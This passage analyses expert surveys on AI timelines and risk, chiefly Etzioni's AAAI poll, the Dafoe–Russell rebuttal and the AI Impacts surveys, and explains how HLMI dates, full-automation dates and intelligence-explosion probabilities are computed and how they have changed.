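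If Kuipers is right, "more than 25 years" may mean little more than "I don't know when". That would be a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it wouldn't support the claim that experts see no threat, because a fellow who can't make predictions past 2041 can't know that 2045 will be safe.

The quarter who answered "never" are better evidence for Etzioni's side. They rejected a step in the argument for a singularity outright, and they are a much larger share than the 4% who ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. But the fellows were judging a machine far ahead of the best human minds in practically every field, while the earlier respondents were judging one that could match a typical person in most professions. At the 2006 conference, where the question was about every aspect of human intelligence, 41% had said "never". Some of the fellows who meant "probably not" may also have chosen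 "never" because Etzioni's form had no closer option.

### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

Stuart Russell had picked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly object that the poll did not ask about danger. Etzioni's subtitle said that "few believe AI is a threat to humanity" among the people who should know, but he had asked them only for a date. He had then counted Russell, one of the field's most prominent worriers, among the experts who saw no threat.

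Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%. The correction is fair, but the evidence is modest. Only 29 of the hundred people in that group replied, so "more than half" may mean about fifteen researchers. One of the two outcomes, "on balance bad", can also fall far short of extinction, and the group's average probability for the worst outcome was 8%.

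Decades before either poll, Michie had asked computer scientists about the danger. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who answered called the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie had first tried the questionnaire on a smaller group, at a meeting he organised on Lake Como in June 1972. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell 2023) describes how he gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last. The group listed specific dangers, such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, but still concluded that the field needed more time to develop. Powell argues that threats to funding helped produce this caution. Researchers can therefore take a risk seriously in a survey and still prefer to deal with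 it later.

Dafoe and Russell also argue that the date could not refute Bostrom, because his book says its argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close. Bostrom had also written that the median estimates in the expert surveys put too little probability on late dates, so he was more cautious about timing than his own respondents. Dafoe and Russell compare Etzioni's reasoning with ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

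The comparison with climate change counts against the idea that a threat can be dismissed just because it is far off. But climate scientists can already measure the process that worries them, while researchers in 2016 knew little about how a superintelligent machine would work, so the comparison doesn't show that work on AI risk should start at once. When to start depends partly on whether people can design useful precautions in advance. Etzioni did not ask his respondents about any of these issues.

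Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell reply that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down is not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. They also suggest that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. The percentage is correct, since 60 of the 80 fellows gave some date, but "inevitable" overstates their answers, because people can name the most likely period for an event without being sure that it will happen. The same results could be given very different headlines, but Dafoe and Russell's would have been no more accurate than Etzioni's.

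Bostrom and Dafoe analyzed the polls in more detail and found that the polls' results were similar, according to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom worked and Dafoe was a research associate. The institute had a stake in the dispute, but the published figures support the same conclusion.

In a short, friendly response on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, an apology he said Bostrom had accepted. He agreed with his critics that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He thought his article had supplied such data. He said that they still disagreed on many details and that time would tell. He did not defend his use of the 25-year cutoff or explain how a question about dates could measure a belief about danger.

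### How compatible numbers led to opposite headlines

Sixteen months before Etzioni's article, the security company Sophos reported on the earlier poll under the headline *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). The "1 in 5" came from the 18% probability that respondents on average gave to an existential catastrophe, so the headline turned a mean probability into a share of people. The published mean would be 18% if every respondent had answered 18%, in which case nobody believed that a catastrophe would happen, but also if about a fifth of them had been certain of a catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out. The figure also depends heavily on the AGI attendees, and the same mistake applied to the most-cited authors alone would have produced a headline about one expert in twelve.

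Etzioni's article made the opposite mistake by treating a late date as a lack of concern. Without these interpretations, the two polls fit together well. The most-cited authors and the AAAI fellows were both senior groups of mostly technical researchers. The typical most-cited author gave HLMI an even chance by 2050 and superintelligence an even chance within thirty years of that. If the fellows held similar views, few would have expected superintelligence by 2041, most would have chosen "more than 25 years", and a substantial minority would have doubted that it would ever come. Their answers followed this pattern. The match is only weak evidence that the two groups agreed, because Etzioni's categories are so broad that many different sets of beliefs would have produced it, but nothing in his results contradicts the earlier poll.

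Russell took part in both polls. In a comment on the first questionnaire, which PT-AI published under his name, he wrote that progress was rapid and that AI would be harder to control than engineered organisms. "It is time to grow up," he wrote of his field. In Etzioni's poll, he was one of the 54 people whose answers supposedly showed that experts weren't worried. He could have given both responses without changing his mind.

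The pollsters also described much the same period differently. Müller and Bostrom conclude that superintelligence is likely "in a few decades" and quite possibly bad for humanity, which they consider reason enough to study its effects before it is too late. Etzioni placed anything more than 25 years away beyond the horizon. Both descriptions can apply to a machine that arrives in 2060, and the choice between them depends on how far ahead one thinks people should prepare, which neither poll asked the researchers.

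## The AI Impacts surveys: when researchers expect human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom ran their poll only once, as did Etzioni, so neither poll could show whether researchers' views were changing. AI Impacts, the think tank that Katja Grace leads, has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and her co-authors reported the first round, from 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The later rounds took place in the summer of 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts counts 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Its website describes the 2024 survey as the largest of its time, which is presumably a mistake, since the 2023 survey had many more respondents.

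The 2024 results were published in September 2026, when the answers were more than eighteen months old, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The newest figures in the series therefore show what researchers thought before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 came out.

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at large machine-learning venues. In its *FAQ*, Grace explains that the survey rounds are very similar, except that she and her colleagues have added a few questions and, since 2023, have recruited from six venues instead of two. How well these researchers represent the whole field is a separate question.

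The main question is about HLMI, which AI Impacts defines as machines that beat human workers at every task. Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. They are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This is a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, so it is not surprising that the 2016 respondents gave a later 50% year, 2061, than the 2040 of the earlier poll.

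### How AI Impacts produces a 50% year

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve, fits a complete curve to those points, and averages the curves across respondents. The headline dates come from that average.

Suppose that two researchers, Anna and Ben, take part. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance of HLMI within 6 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 46. Ben's answers are 25, 80 and 185 years. These points say nothing about, for example, Anna's estimate for 37 years, so AI Impacts fills the gaps with a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves that start at zero, rise and then flatten out towards 100%, sometimes over a very long period. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and a computer looks for the pair that brings the curve closest to the three answers. Anna's answers fit a curve with k = 2 and θ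 = 11.9 years almost exactly, and Ben's fit one with k = 2 and θ = 47.7 years. When k is 2, the chance that HLMI has arrived within t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)·e^(−t/θ)

The last step is to take each year in turn and average the two probabilities.

| Years after the survey | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 37 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 80 | 99% | 50% | 75% |

The average reaches 50% after 37 years, so if Anna and Ben had taken part in 2023, AI Impacts would have reported a 50% year of 2060. Neither gave that date, and it is 13 years before 2073, the midpoint between their own 50% years. It is closer to Anna's year because by 2060 she is nearly sure that HLMI has arrived, while Ben gives that some chance.

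A firm sceptic can make the group's date much later. If a third researcher, Clara, thinks HLMI is many centuries off, her curve stays close to zero for the first century. Anna's and Ben's probabilities must then add up to 150% before the average of all three reaches 50%, which takes about 81 years, 44 years longer than without Clara. No single person has that much influence in a survey of hundreds, but the share of people like Clara strongly affects the date.

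The result therefore differs from the median answer, which a reader might expect it to be. The paper on the 2016 survey reports that the median respondent gave full automation of labor (machines able to do every occupation) an even chance within 100 years. The averaged curve reached 50% only after 122 years. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the HLMI date from the 2023 survey a median estimate. This is imprecise, because half the respondents did not necessarily give an earlier date.

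An averaged curve also hides how much individual forecasts differ. The forum post *2022 ai expert survey results* plots the curve inferred for each respondent in 2022, and almost any combination of year and probability roughly matches somebody's answers. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski, who analysed the survey data, recommends against reducing the forecasts to the single year when the probability reaches 50%. For a very short summary, he suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

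### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Anna and Ben gave years for fixed probabilities. AI Impacts instead gives some respondents a few intervals and asks for the chance of HLMI within each. Both forms yield three points, so the same procedure can turn either kind of answer into a curve and average all the curves.

The two forms of the question should give the same result, but they don't. When the first results came out in 2017, Grace reported that respondents asked when there would be an even chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The fixed-year form also produced later forecasts for most of the individual tasks and occupations. It had done the same in a trial with members of the public, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers.

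The reason for this is less clear. One possibility is that respondents asked for the chance of something extraordinary within a stated period start from a low number and do not adjust it enough. Respondents asked to name the year for a 50% chance have already accepted that such a year exists. Averaging the answers to the two forms gives a compromise, but there is no particular reason to think researchers' actual beliefs lie halfway between them.

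### How the dates moved

The table gives the 50% years from each round. Portfolio is the source for the 2024 figures.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 104 or 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The published HLMI date from the 2022 survey is either 2059 or 2060, depending on the source. AI Impacts first reported a wait of 37 years, which gives 2059, the date that Portfolio repeats. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, puts the new date at 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous one, which implies 2060. The difference is minor and most likely comes from rounding. The averaged curve gives a wait that is probably not a whole number of years, and that wait is added to a survey date in mid-2022.

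Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers expecting HLMI at an earlier date. The expected date barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier between 2023 and 2024.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only fourteen months apart, according to AI Impacts' *2023 ai survey of 2778 six things*. Forecasts probably dropped between them because OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 in that time, and researchers were surprised by how good these systems were. But AI Impacts also went from two venues to six in the 2023 survey, so a somewhat different group of people answered. A change of wording was not the main cause, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the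 questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. The further drop in 2024 slightly supports the explanation that researchers were surprised, because that survey used the same number of venues as the 2023 one.

The early end of the distribution deserves as much attention as its midpoint, 2047. In 2023 the averaged curve gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027, only four years after the survey. A reader who sees only "2047" could wrongly conclude that researchers saw almost no chance of HLMI in the next few years.

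### Every task or every occupation

Researchers expect full automation of labor much later than HLMI, which is the oddest result in the series. AI Impacts counts an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same instructions about juries and feasibility as for HLMI. Labor is fully automated when this holds for every occupation.

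Respondents expected full automation to come 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey and 56 years after it in the 2024 survey. These gaps are surprising because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, full automation should come at the same time as HLMI or soon after. The gap was smaller between the years by which respondents gave a 10% chance, which in the 2023 survey were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

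AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of its questions, so the two dates come largely from different people, and the gap between them doesn't show that the typical respondent holds contradictory views. But because the questions are assigned at random, the two groups should have similar opinions on average, so the gap must come mostly from the questions.

Grace and her co-authors say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know what causes the gap. They mention several differences between the questions that might contribute, and Portfolio reports that they were still unsure after the 2024 round.

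It is debatable how tasks relate to occupations. Respondents may think of tasks as separate pieces of work with a clear beginning and end, like the problems used to test AI systems. But a head teacher also has to notice what work needs doing and answer for the results. Someone who reads "every task" as a long list of test problems could therefore expect machines to complete the list decades before they could run a school. The definition doesn't support that reading, since noticing what needs doing is also a task, but people answering a long questionnaire don't study definitions closely.

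Another difference is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations could allow for wars, bans or economic collapse, which would make their dates later. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain much of the gap. On a simple curve through the 2023 dates for HLMI (10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047), a 20% chance of a disruption so bad that HLMI never arrives would move the 50% year from 2047 to about 2057. Moving it to 2116 would require a chance of about 46%. Some AI researchers may think such a disruption is that likely, but it seems unlikely that the average respondent does.

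The order of the questions seems the most promising explanation for the gap between the two dates. Before respondents consider all occupations together, they estimate dates for particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. They therefore have a hard-to-automate job in mind when they reach the question about every job. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such reminder. AI Impacts could test this explanation by putting the same list of occupations before the HLMI question for half the respondents. If the HLMI date then moved into the next century, the order would be the main cause.

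If the order does matter, it isn't obvious which date to trust more. The list of occupations makes people think of concrete obstacles, which may correct a careless answer about "every task". It may also mislead them, because it is easier to picture what makes surgery difficult today than how someone will solve those difficulties in 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the wording of the full automation question as an example of the framing effects that weaken expert surveys in general. That seems right, since researchers probably have no settled date and base their answers on whatever the question brings to mind.

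A newspaper could accurately report either that researchers expect machines to outperform them at everything by 2042 or that they don't expect machines to be able to take every job until 2098. The earlier date gets most of the attention. Adamczewski's range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, draws on both questions and so at least reflects the conflict between the answers. The trend is more certain than the dates themselves, because both dates have become earlier in each of the last two rounds.

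### The people who answered twice

Forecasts may differ between survey rounds because different people answered. The best way to avoid this problem is to survey the same people again, and one group has done so. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey, ran another with several colleagues in autumn 2019 and published the forecasts in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. Their 296 respondents included both newly contacted researchers and some who had answered in 2016.

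Zhang and colleagues used a slightly less demanding definition of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than AI Impacts. Under their definition, HLMI exists once machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents as a whole gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060, and the newly contacted researchers had views similar to those of the 2016 respondents. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 or 2060 in the 2022 survey, which suggests that opinion barely changed over those six years.

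Among people who answered both surveys, the combined 50% year moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. Their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so Zhang and colleagues could not rule out chance, and the result does not show that researchers had become more pessimistic about progress. But this group showed no sign of the shift towards earlier dates seen in 2023.

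At the same time, forecasts for several near-term milestones became earlier in the 2019 survey. So researchers were impressed by recent results but did not bring forward the date for human-level machines. These views are reasonable together, since someone might think that machines are getting better at language very quickly but that language was never the obstacle to building a machine that can do everything.

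Nobody seems to have surveyed the same researchers in both 2022 and 2023, when the comparison would have been most useful. If AI Impacts had asked the same few hundred people before and after the release of ChatGPT, their answers would have shown how much of the 13-year jump came from the new venues.

### What became of the milestone forecasts

Forecasts for HLMI will stay untested for years, but the 2016 respondents also forecast much narrower achievements, and some of those dates have now arrived. Grace and her co-authors calculated these dates in the same way as the date for HLMI. Each is the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, so a single miss proves little. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would see about half of their milestones arrive early and half late.

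**Translation, by 2024.** The target was translating most kinds of text between popular languages about as well as a fluent bilingual person with no training as a translator. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators, but lagged behind more experienced ones and was weaker in languages with less training text. Since a junior professional is a higher standard than an untrained bilingual, machines probably reached this milestone on time or somewhat early, at least for the most widely used languages.

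The researchers expected that by 2026 AI could write a history essay that would earn high marks in a high-school class and pass a plagiarism check. Their forecast was about three years too late. In 2023 Steffen Herbold and colleagues published *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, in which teachers marked argumentative essays without knowing who or what had written them, and rated ChatGPT's higher than the students'. The essays were not about history and the students may not have been the best in their class, but by then teachers all over the world had seen similar results with their own pupils.

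With very little of 2026 left, the forecast that machines could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person by 2027 looks likely to be wrong. Aurora, an American self-driving company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in spring 2025, but within weeks put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. The system drove the truck by itself, which is real progress. But the job also involves city streets, loading docks, bad weather and vehicle inspections, and a few highway routes in Texas don't show that machines can do all of it to the forecast's standard.

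Other forecasts in the set missed by much more, in both directions. The 2016 respondents expected to wait about 34 years, until around 2050, for a machine that could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 contest. DeepSeek ran the test itself, with a great deal of computing time and on problems that had been public for a year, so the result is not quite the same as winning the contest. Even with a generous allowance for that, the forecast was too late by more than two decades. The respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee within about six years, by 2022, but no robot could do it then. The robots that folded laundry in demonstrations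 two years later were still slower than a person.

Five or six cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and this hand-picked set may be misleading. They do suggest that researchers underestimated machines on text and mathematics and overestimated them on physical work. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its arrival date depends on the slowest ones. A machine that can prove difficult theorems doesn't meet AI Impacts' definition if it can't fold shirts or fit a boiler. Early success in language and mathematics is therefore weaker evidence for an early HLMI than it may appear. It is better evidence for the automation of AI research, which may well happen before most other work is automated, as Chan and colleagues argue.

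The 2023 respondents also gave AI systems at least an even chance of doing each of three specific tasks by 2028: building a payment processing site from scratch without help, downloading and fine-tuning a large language model, and creating a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. By 2025, coding systems could already do versions of the two software tasks, though how reliably depends on how much of the job one counts. The song is harder to judge, because listeners who can't tell an AI song from one by an unfamiliar musician might still be able to tell it from one by a musician they know well.

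## The AI Impacts surveys: whether researchers expect an intelligence explosion

A researcher can expect HLMI by the 2040s without expecting anything dramatic to follow. Separately from its questions about when HLMI will arrive, AI Impacts asked researchers three questions about an intelligence explosion in 2016 and repeated them in 2022 and 2023. The answers are the most direct survey evidence on whether AI researchers expect the runaway acceleration that many people mean by a singularity.

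### The wording of the three questions

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full wording of the argument question, which presents a short argument for an explosion and attributes it to "some people". According to this argument, if AI systems come to do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress in general, "including further progress in AI". In less than five years, this loop "could cause" technological progress to become "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times faster). Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct" on a five-band scale from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%).

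In the speed-up question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They estimate the chance that machine intelligence will make the pace of technological improvement worldwide "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)", both in the first two years after HLMI and in the first thirty.

The superintelligence question uses the same assumption and the same two periods. Respondents estimate the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which AI Impacts explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

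This wording affects what the answers mean. The argument is conditional on AI doing nearly all research, so a respondent can call it correct while believing that AI will never get that far. It also claims only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect, so someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold speed-up may reasonably agree. But a careful respondent may accept the feedback loop and still reject the argument, because a tenfold gain in under five years is an extreme claim. AI Impacts also shows respondents the case for an explosion without any case against it, such as a shortage of computing power, which may raise agreement somewhat.

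A respondent may give a high chance of a speed-up within thirty years without believing in recursive self-improvement. By definition, HLMI does research better and more cheaply than people, and a company can run many copies of one program. Millions of machine scientists could make technology advance much faster even if none of them designed a better successor.

Because the superintelligence question includes the phrase "or vastly cheaper", a machine no more capable than a good human professional would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much to run. HLMI already costs less than human workers and computing tends to get cheaper, so a few decades of ordinary hardware progress might be enough. Respondents who read the question this way should have given very high probabilities at the thirty-year horizon. Most did not, so they were probably thinking of ability rather than cost.

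### The answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The medians come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
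| Vastly better machines within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

These groups are much smaller than the full surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts asked no participant more than one of the three questions, and the three together drew about 880 answers from 2,778 participants. In 2016 and 2022 there were more answers than respondents, so some people must have answered more than one question.

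AI Impacts has published the full distribution of answers to the argument question. The 2016 column below uses the figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which differ by at most one point from those AI Impacts later gave for that year.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
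| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

Portfolio's account of the December 2024 round concentrates on the HLMI date and the risk of catastrophe, so the comparison here stops at 2023.

Grace and her co-authors point out that since 2016 a majority of respondents have rated the argument for an intelligence explosion as about even, likely or quite likely to be right (50% or 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023). But 71% of the 2023 respondents rated it as about even or worse, and only 29% thought it more likely right than wrong. The 24% who chose "about even" in 2023 are counted in both majorities.

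The shares also varied between surveys, although the median did not change. "Likely" rose from 17% in 2016 to 26% in 2022, more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, then fell to 20% in 2023. "Quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%, then rose to 9%. These shifts largely cancel out in the average, which is 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023 if each answer is replaced by the middle of its band.

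The 2016 paper also gives interquartile ranges for the two-year questions. The median respondent saw a 20% chance of a dramatic, tenfold speed-up within two years of HLMI, with a range from 5% to 50%. This means at least a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or more, and at least a quarter put it at 5% or less. For vastly better machines within two years, the median was 10% and the range was 1% to 25%.

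### A median near one half

A person who gives the argument a 50% chance of being right thinks an intelligence explosion is as likely as not, so counting that answer as a "yes" or a "no" would misreport it. Some people who ticked "about even" probably had no worked-out estimate and meant that they didn't know, since the form had no other option for that.

The median of a group is even harder to interpret, because it can be near one half even if few people are undecided. If 45 people in a hundred were sure that the argument was right, 45 were sure that it was wrong and ten were undecided, the median would be "about even". The actual answers were between this kind of split and general indecision. The 2023 respondents were spread over the five bands in close to equal shares of 20%, with somewhat more in the lower bands. The median describes the field poorly because the respondents had no common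 view.

The median also lies close to the lower edge of its band, since 47% of respondents in 2023 chose "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". If about ten of the 299 had chosen "unlikely" instead of "about even", the median would have dropped to 21–40%, and the published summary would have been that researchers think the argument is unlikely to be right. By contrast, more than sixty would have had to choose a higher answer for the median to reach "likely".

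Grace and her co-authors have summarized the answers in slightly different ways. In the paper on the 2016 survey, they called explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable", citing the two-year figures of 10% and 20% in the main text. The thirty-year figure for a speed-up, 80%, appears only in the supplement. In the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, they concluded that the typical respondent did not, on the whole, foresee a rapid acceleration but still gave the idea "substantial credence". The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, says a little more bluntly that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion, but still gave the possibility substantial credence.

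The conclusion is fair if an explosion has to be sudden. Researchers who see a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up and a 10% chance of vastly better machines, both within two years, do not expect either outcome. But those chances are far too high to dismiss.

The same conclusion seems too cautious for the longer period. The median respondent thought a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI was 80% likely. If, for example, technology began to advance ten times as fast ten years after HLMI, the next twenty years would bring two centuries of progress at the old rate. Vinge might well have recognised that as his singularity, even though it took a decade to begin. So the median respondent did expect extraordinary change if HLMI arrives, but not immediately.

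The two figures for each event allow a rough estimate of when the typical respondent would give it even odds. If the chance of a speed-up rises in a straight line from 20% after two years to 80% after thirty, it passes 50% sixteen years after HLMI. A curve that climbs fast and then flattens is more realistic, since a fifth of the probability falls in the first two years. The Weibull distribution, a common curve of that kind, reaches 50% after nine or ten years. For vastly better machines, the two methods give about 24 and 21 years. These estimates depend on the assumed curve, but both put the speed-up well before the vastly better machines. Respondents seem to have pictured human-level machines transforming technology first, and machines far beyond any human emerging from that.

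The same curves give a 26–35% chance of a speed-up within five years of HLMI, a period comparable to the five years in the argument question. That is lower than the 41–60% chance respondents gave the argument. The word "could" in the argument may account for much of the difference, because it is easier to agree that something could happen than to predict that it will. Different people also answered the two questions in 2023, and round numbers allow only a rough comparison.

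### Combining the answers

None of these percentages is the chance of an intelligence explosion. The speed-up and superintelligence questions assume HLMI, so a forecast must also include how likely HLMI is to arrive and when.

For one person the calculation is simple. Take a researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and vastly better machines a 60% chance within thirty years of HLMI. If HLMI arrives by 2047, thirty years later is 2077 at the latest. The chance of both by 2077 is then at least

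0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30%.

The figure is "at least" 30% because the multiplication leaves out cases where HLMI arrives later, such as in 2055, and vastly better machines follow by 2070. The same calculation with the two-year figure of 10% gives at least 5% by 2049.

The result holds only if the 60% doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, and it may well depend on that. A researcher might think that early HLMI would mean intelligence is easier to build than expected, so vastly better machines would follow quickly. They might give 80% if HLMI comes by 2047 and 40% if it comes later. Their answer to the survey question would still be 60%, the average of the two, but the chance of both by 2077 would be at least 40%. Another researcher might think that early HLMI would leave the world short of the computing power needed for the next step, and reverse the two figures, which would make the minimum 20%.

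The survey medians for 2023 match this researcher's figures, but they don't show that AI researchers see a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077. The median answers to the two questions can come from different people, and the combined chance depends on which answers came from the same person. Suppose that three researchers between them give chances of 10%, 50% and 90% for HLMI by 2047, and chances of 10%, 60% and 90% for vastly better machines within thirty years of it. The medians are 50% and 60% however the answers pair up.

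| How the answers pair up | Chance of both, for each person | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% with 10%, 50% with 60%, 90% with 90% | 1%, 30%, 81% | 30% |
| 10% with 90%, 50% with 60%, 90% with 10% | 9%, 30%, 9% | 9% |
| 10% with 10%, 50% with 90%, 90% with 60% | 1%, 45%, 54% | 45% |

The same published medians are therefore consistent with a typical forecast of 9%, 30% or 45%. In the first pairing, the field is split into enthusiasts and sceptics. In the second, the people who expect HLMI soon are the ones who expect little to come of it, perhaps because they regard it as a fairly ordinary technology.

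Another complication is that 2047 comes from an averaged curve and is not a median answer. The proper method is to multiply each respondent's own two figures, then take the median of the products. AI Impacts publishes the anonymised responses, so anyone can do this for the respondents who answered both questions.

### Why researchers might doubt a fast explosion

Other survey answers help explain why so few respondents expected a sudden takeoff. An intelligence explosion begins when machines take over AI research, and many respondents thought their own kind of work would be among the last to be automated. When respondents in 2023 named a job that machines would take over late, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences, with 77. Health care, management and the arts were all named less often.

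The 2016 respondents also expected the job of AI researcher to be automated very late. Those with first degrees from European universities gave an even chance that machines could do it within 80 years, compared with 109 years for Asian universities and 124 for North American ones. All three figures are far beyond the 45 years that the whole group gave for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people must also do AI research. People may see more difficulty in work they know from the inside, which would make these dates too late. Chan and colleagues think the order of automation could be roughly the reverse.

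If respondents are right about the order in which work will be automated, the feedback loop would start only after machines had taken over most other work. The argument question does not reveal this disagreement, because its premise is that AI already does nearly all research.

In another set of questions, AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with less of some input. With half as much research effort, the median respondent in 2022 thought, the field would have made 25% less progress. This bears directly on the explosion, since the main thing that automated research adds is research effort. Suppose that progress grows with effort raised to a fixed power λ. The answer then implies

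0.5^λ = 0.75, so λ ≈ 0.42.

Ten times the effort would make progress only about 2.6 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast, as in the speed-up question, would take about 260 times the effort. Human-level machines might supply that effort because companies can copy programs, unlike scientists, but every copy needs a computer to run on. The respondents thought computing mattered more than effort. They estimated that progress would have been 60% lower if the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of five instead of twenty. Someone who holds both views has good reason to expect machine researchers to speed up progress, but also to doubt that they could make it ten times as fast within two years.

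This calculation assumes a power law and uses it to extrapolate from a guess about halving the number of researchers to multiplying it by hundreds. Grace and her co-authors also think some respondents may have misunderstood the questions about inputs, because suspiciously many in 2023 answered that a cut would have made no difference or would have eliminated all progress.

### Why the answers barely moved

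Grace and her co-authors call the stability of the explosion answers since 2016 remarkable. It does look odd at first, because the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, while the medians for the explosion argument and the speed-up stayed the same. Only the median probability of vastly better machines within thirty years of HLMI changed, rising from 50% to 60% by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

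Nearly all of that shift came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both sets of answers had stayed about the same before then, so only that interval needs explaining.

Much of the explanation is probably that the speed-up and superintelligence questions concern what happens after HLMI, and expecting HLMI sooner is no reason to change one's forecast of what follows it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers a reason to expect HLMI sooner but little evidence about whether automated research would speed up further research, since AI was still doing little of the research in 2023.

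The surveys can also miss changes in opinion. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so a median of 20% can stay at 20% while many people on either side of it change their minds. The argument question only lets them choose a band twenty points wide. With 386 answers in 2022 and about 300 in 2023, a real change of five points in the share who gave the argument about even odds or better would be hard to tell from chance. The HLMI question can detect smaller changes, because it had 1,714 answers in 2023 and its date can shift by a year at a time.

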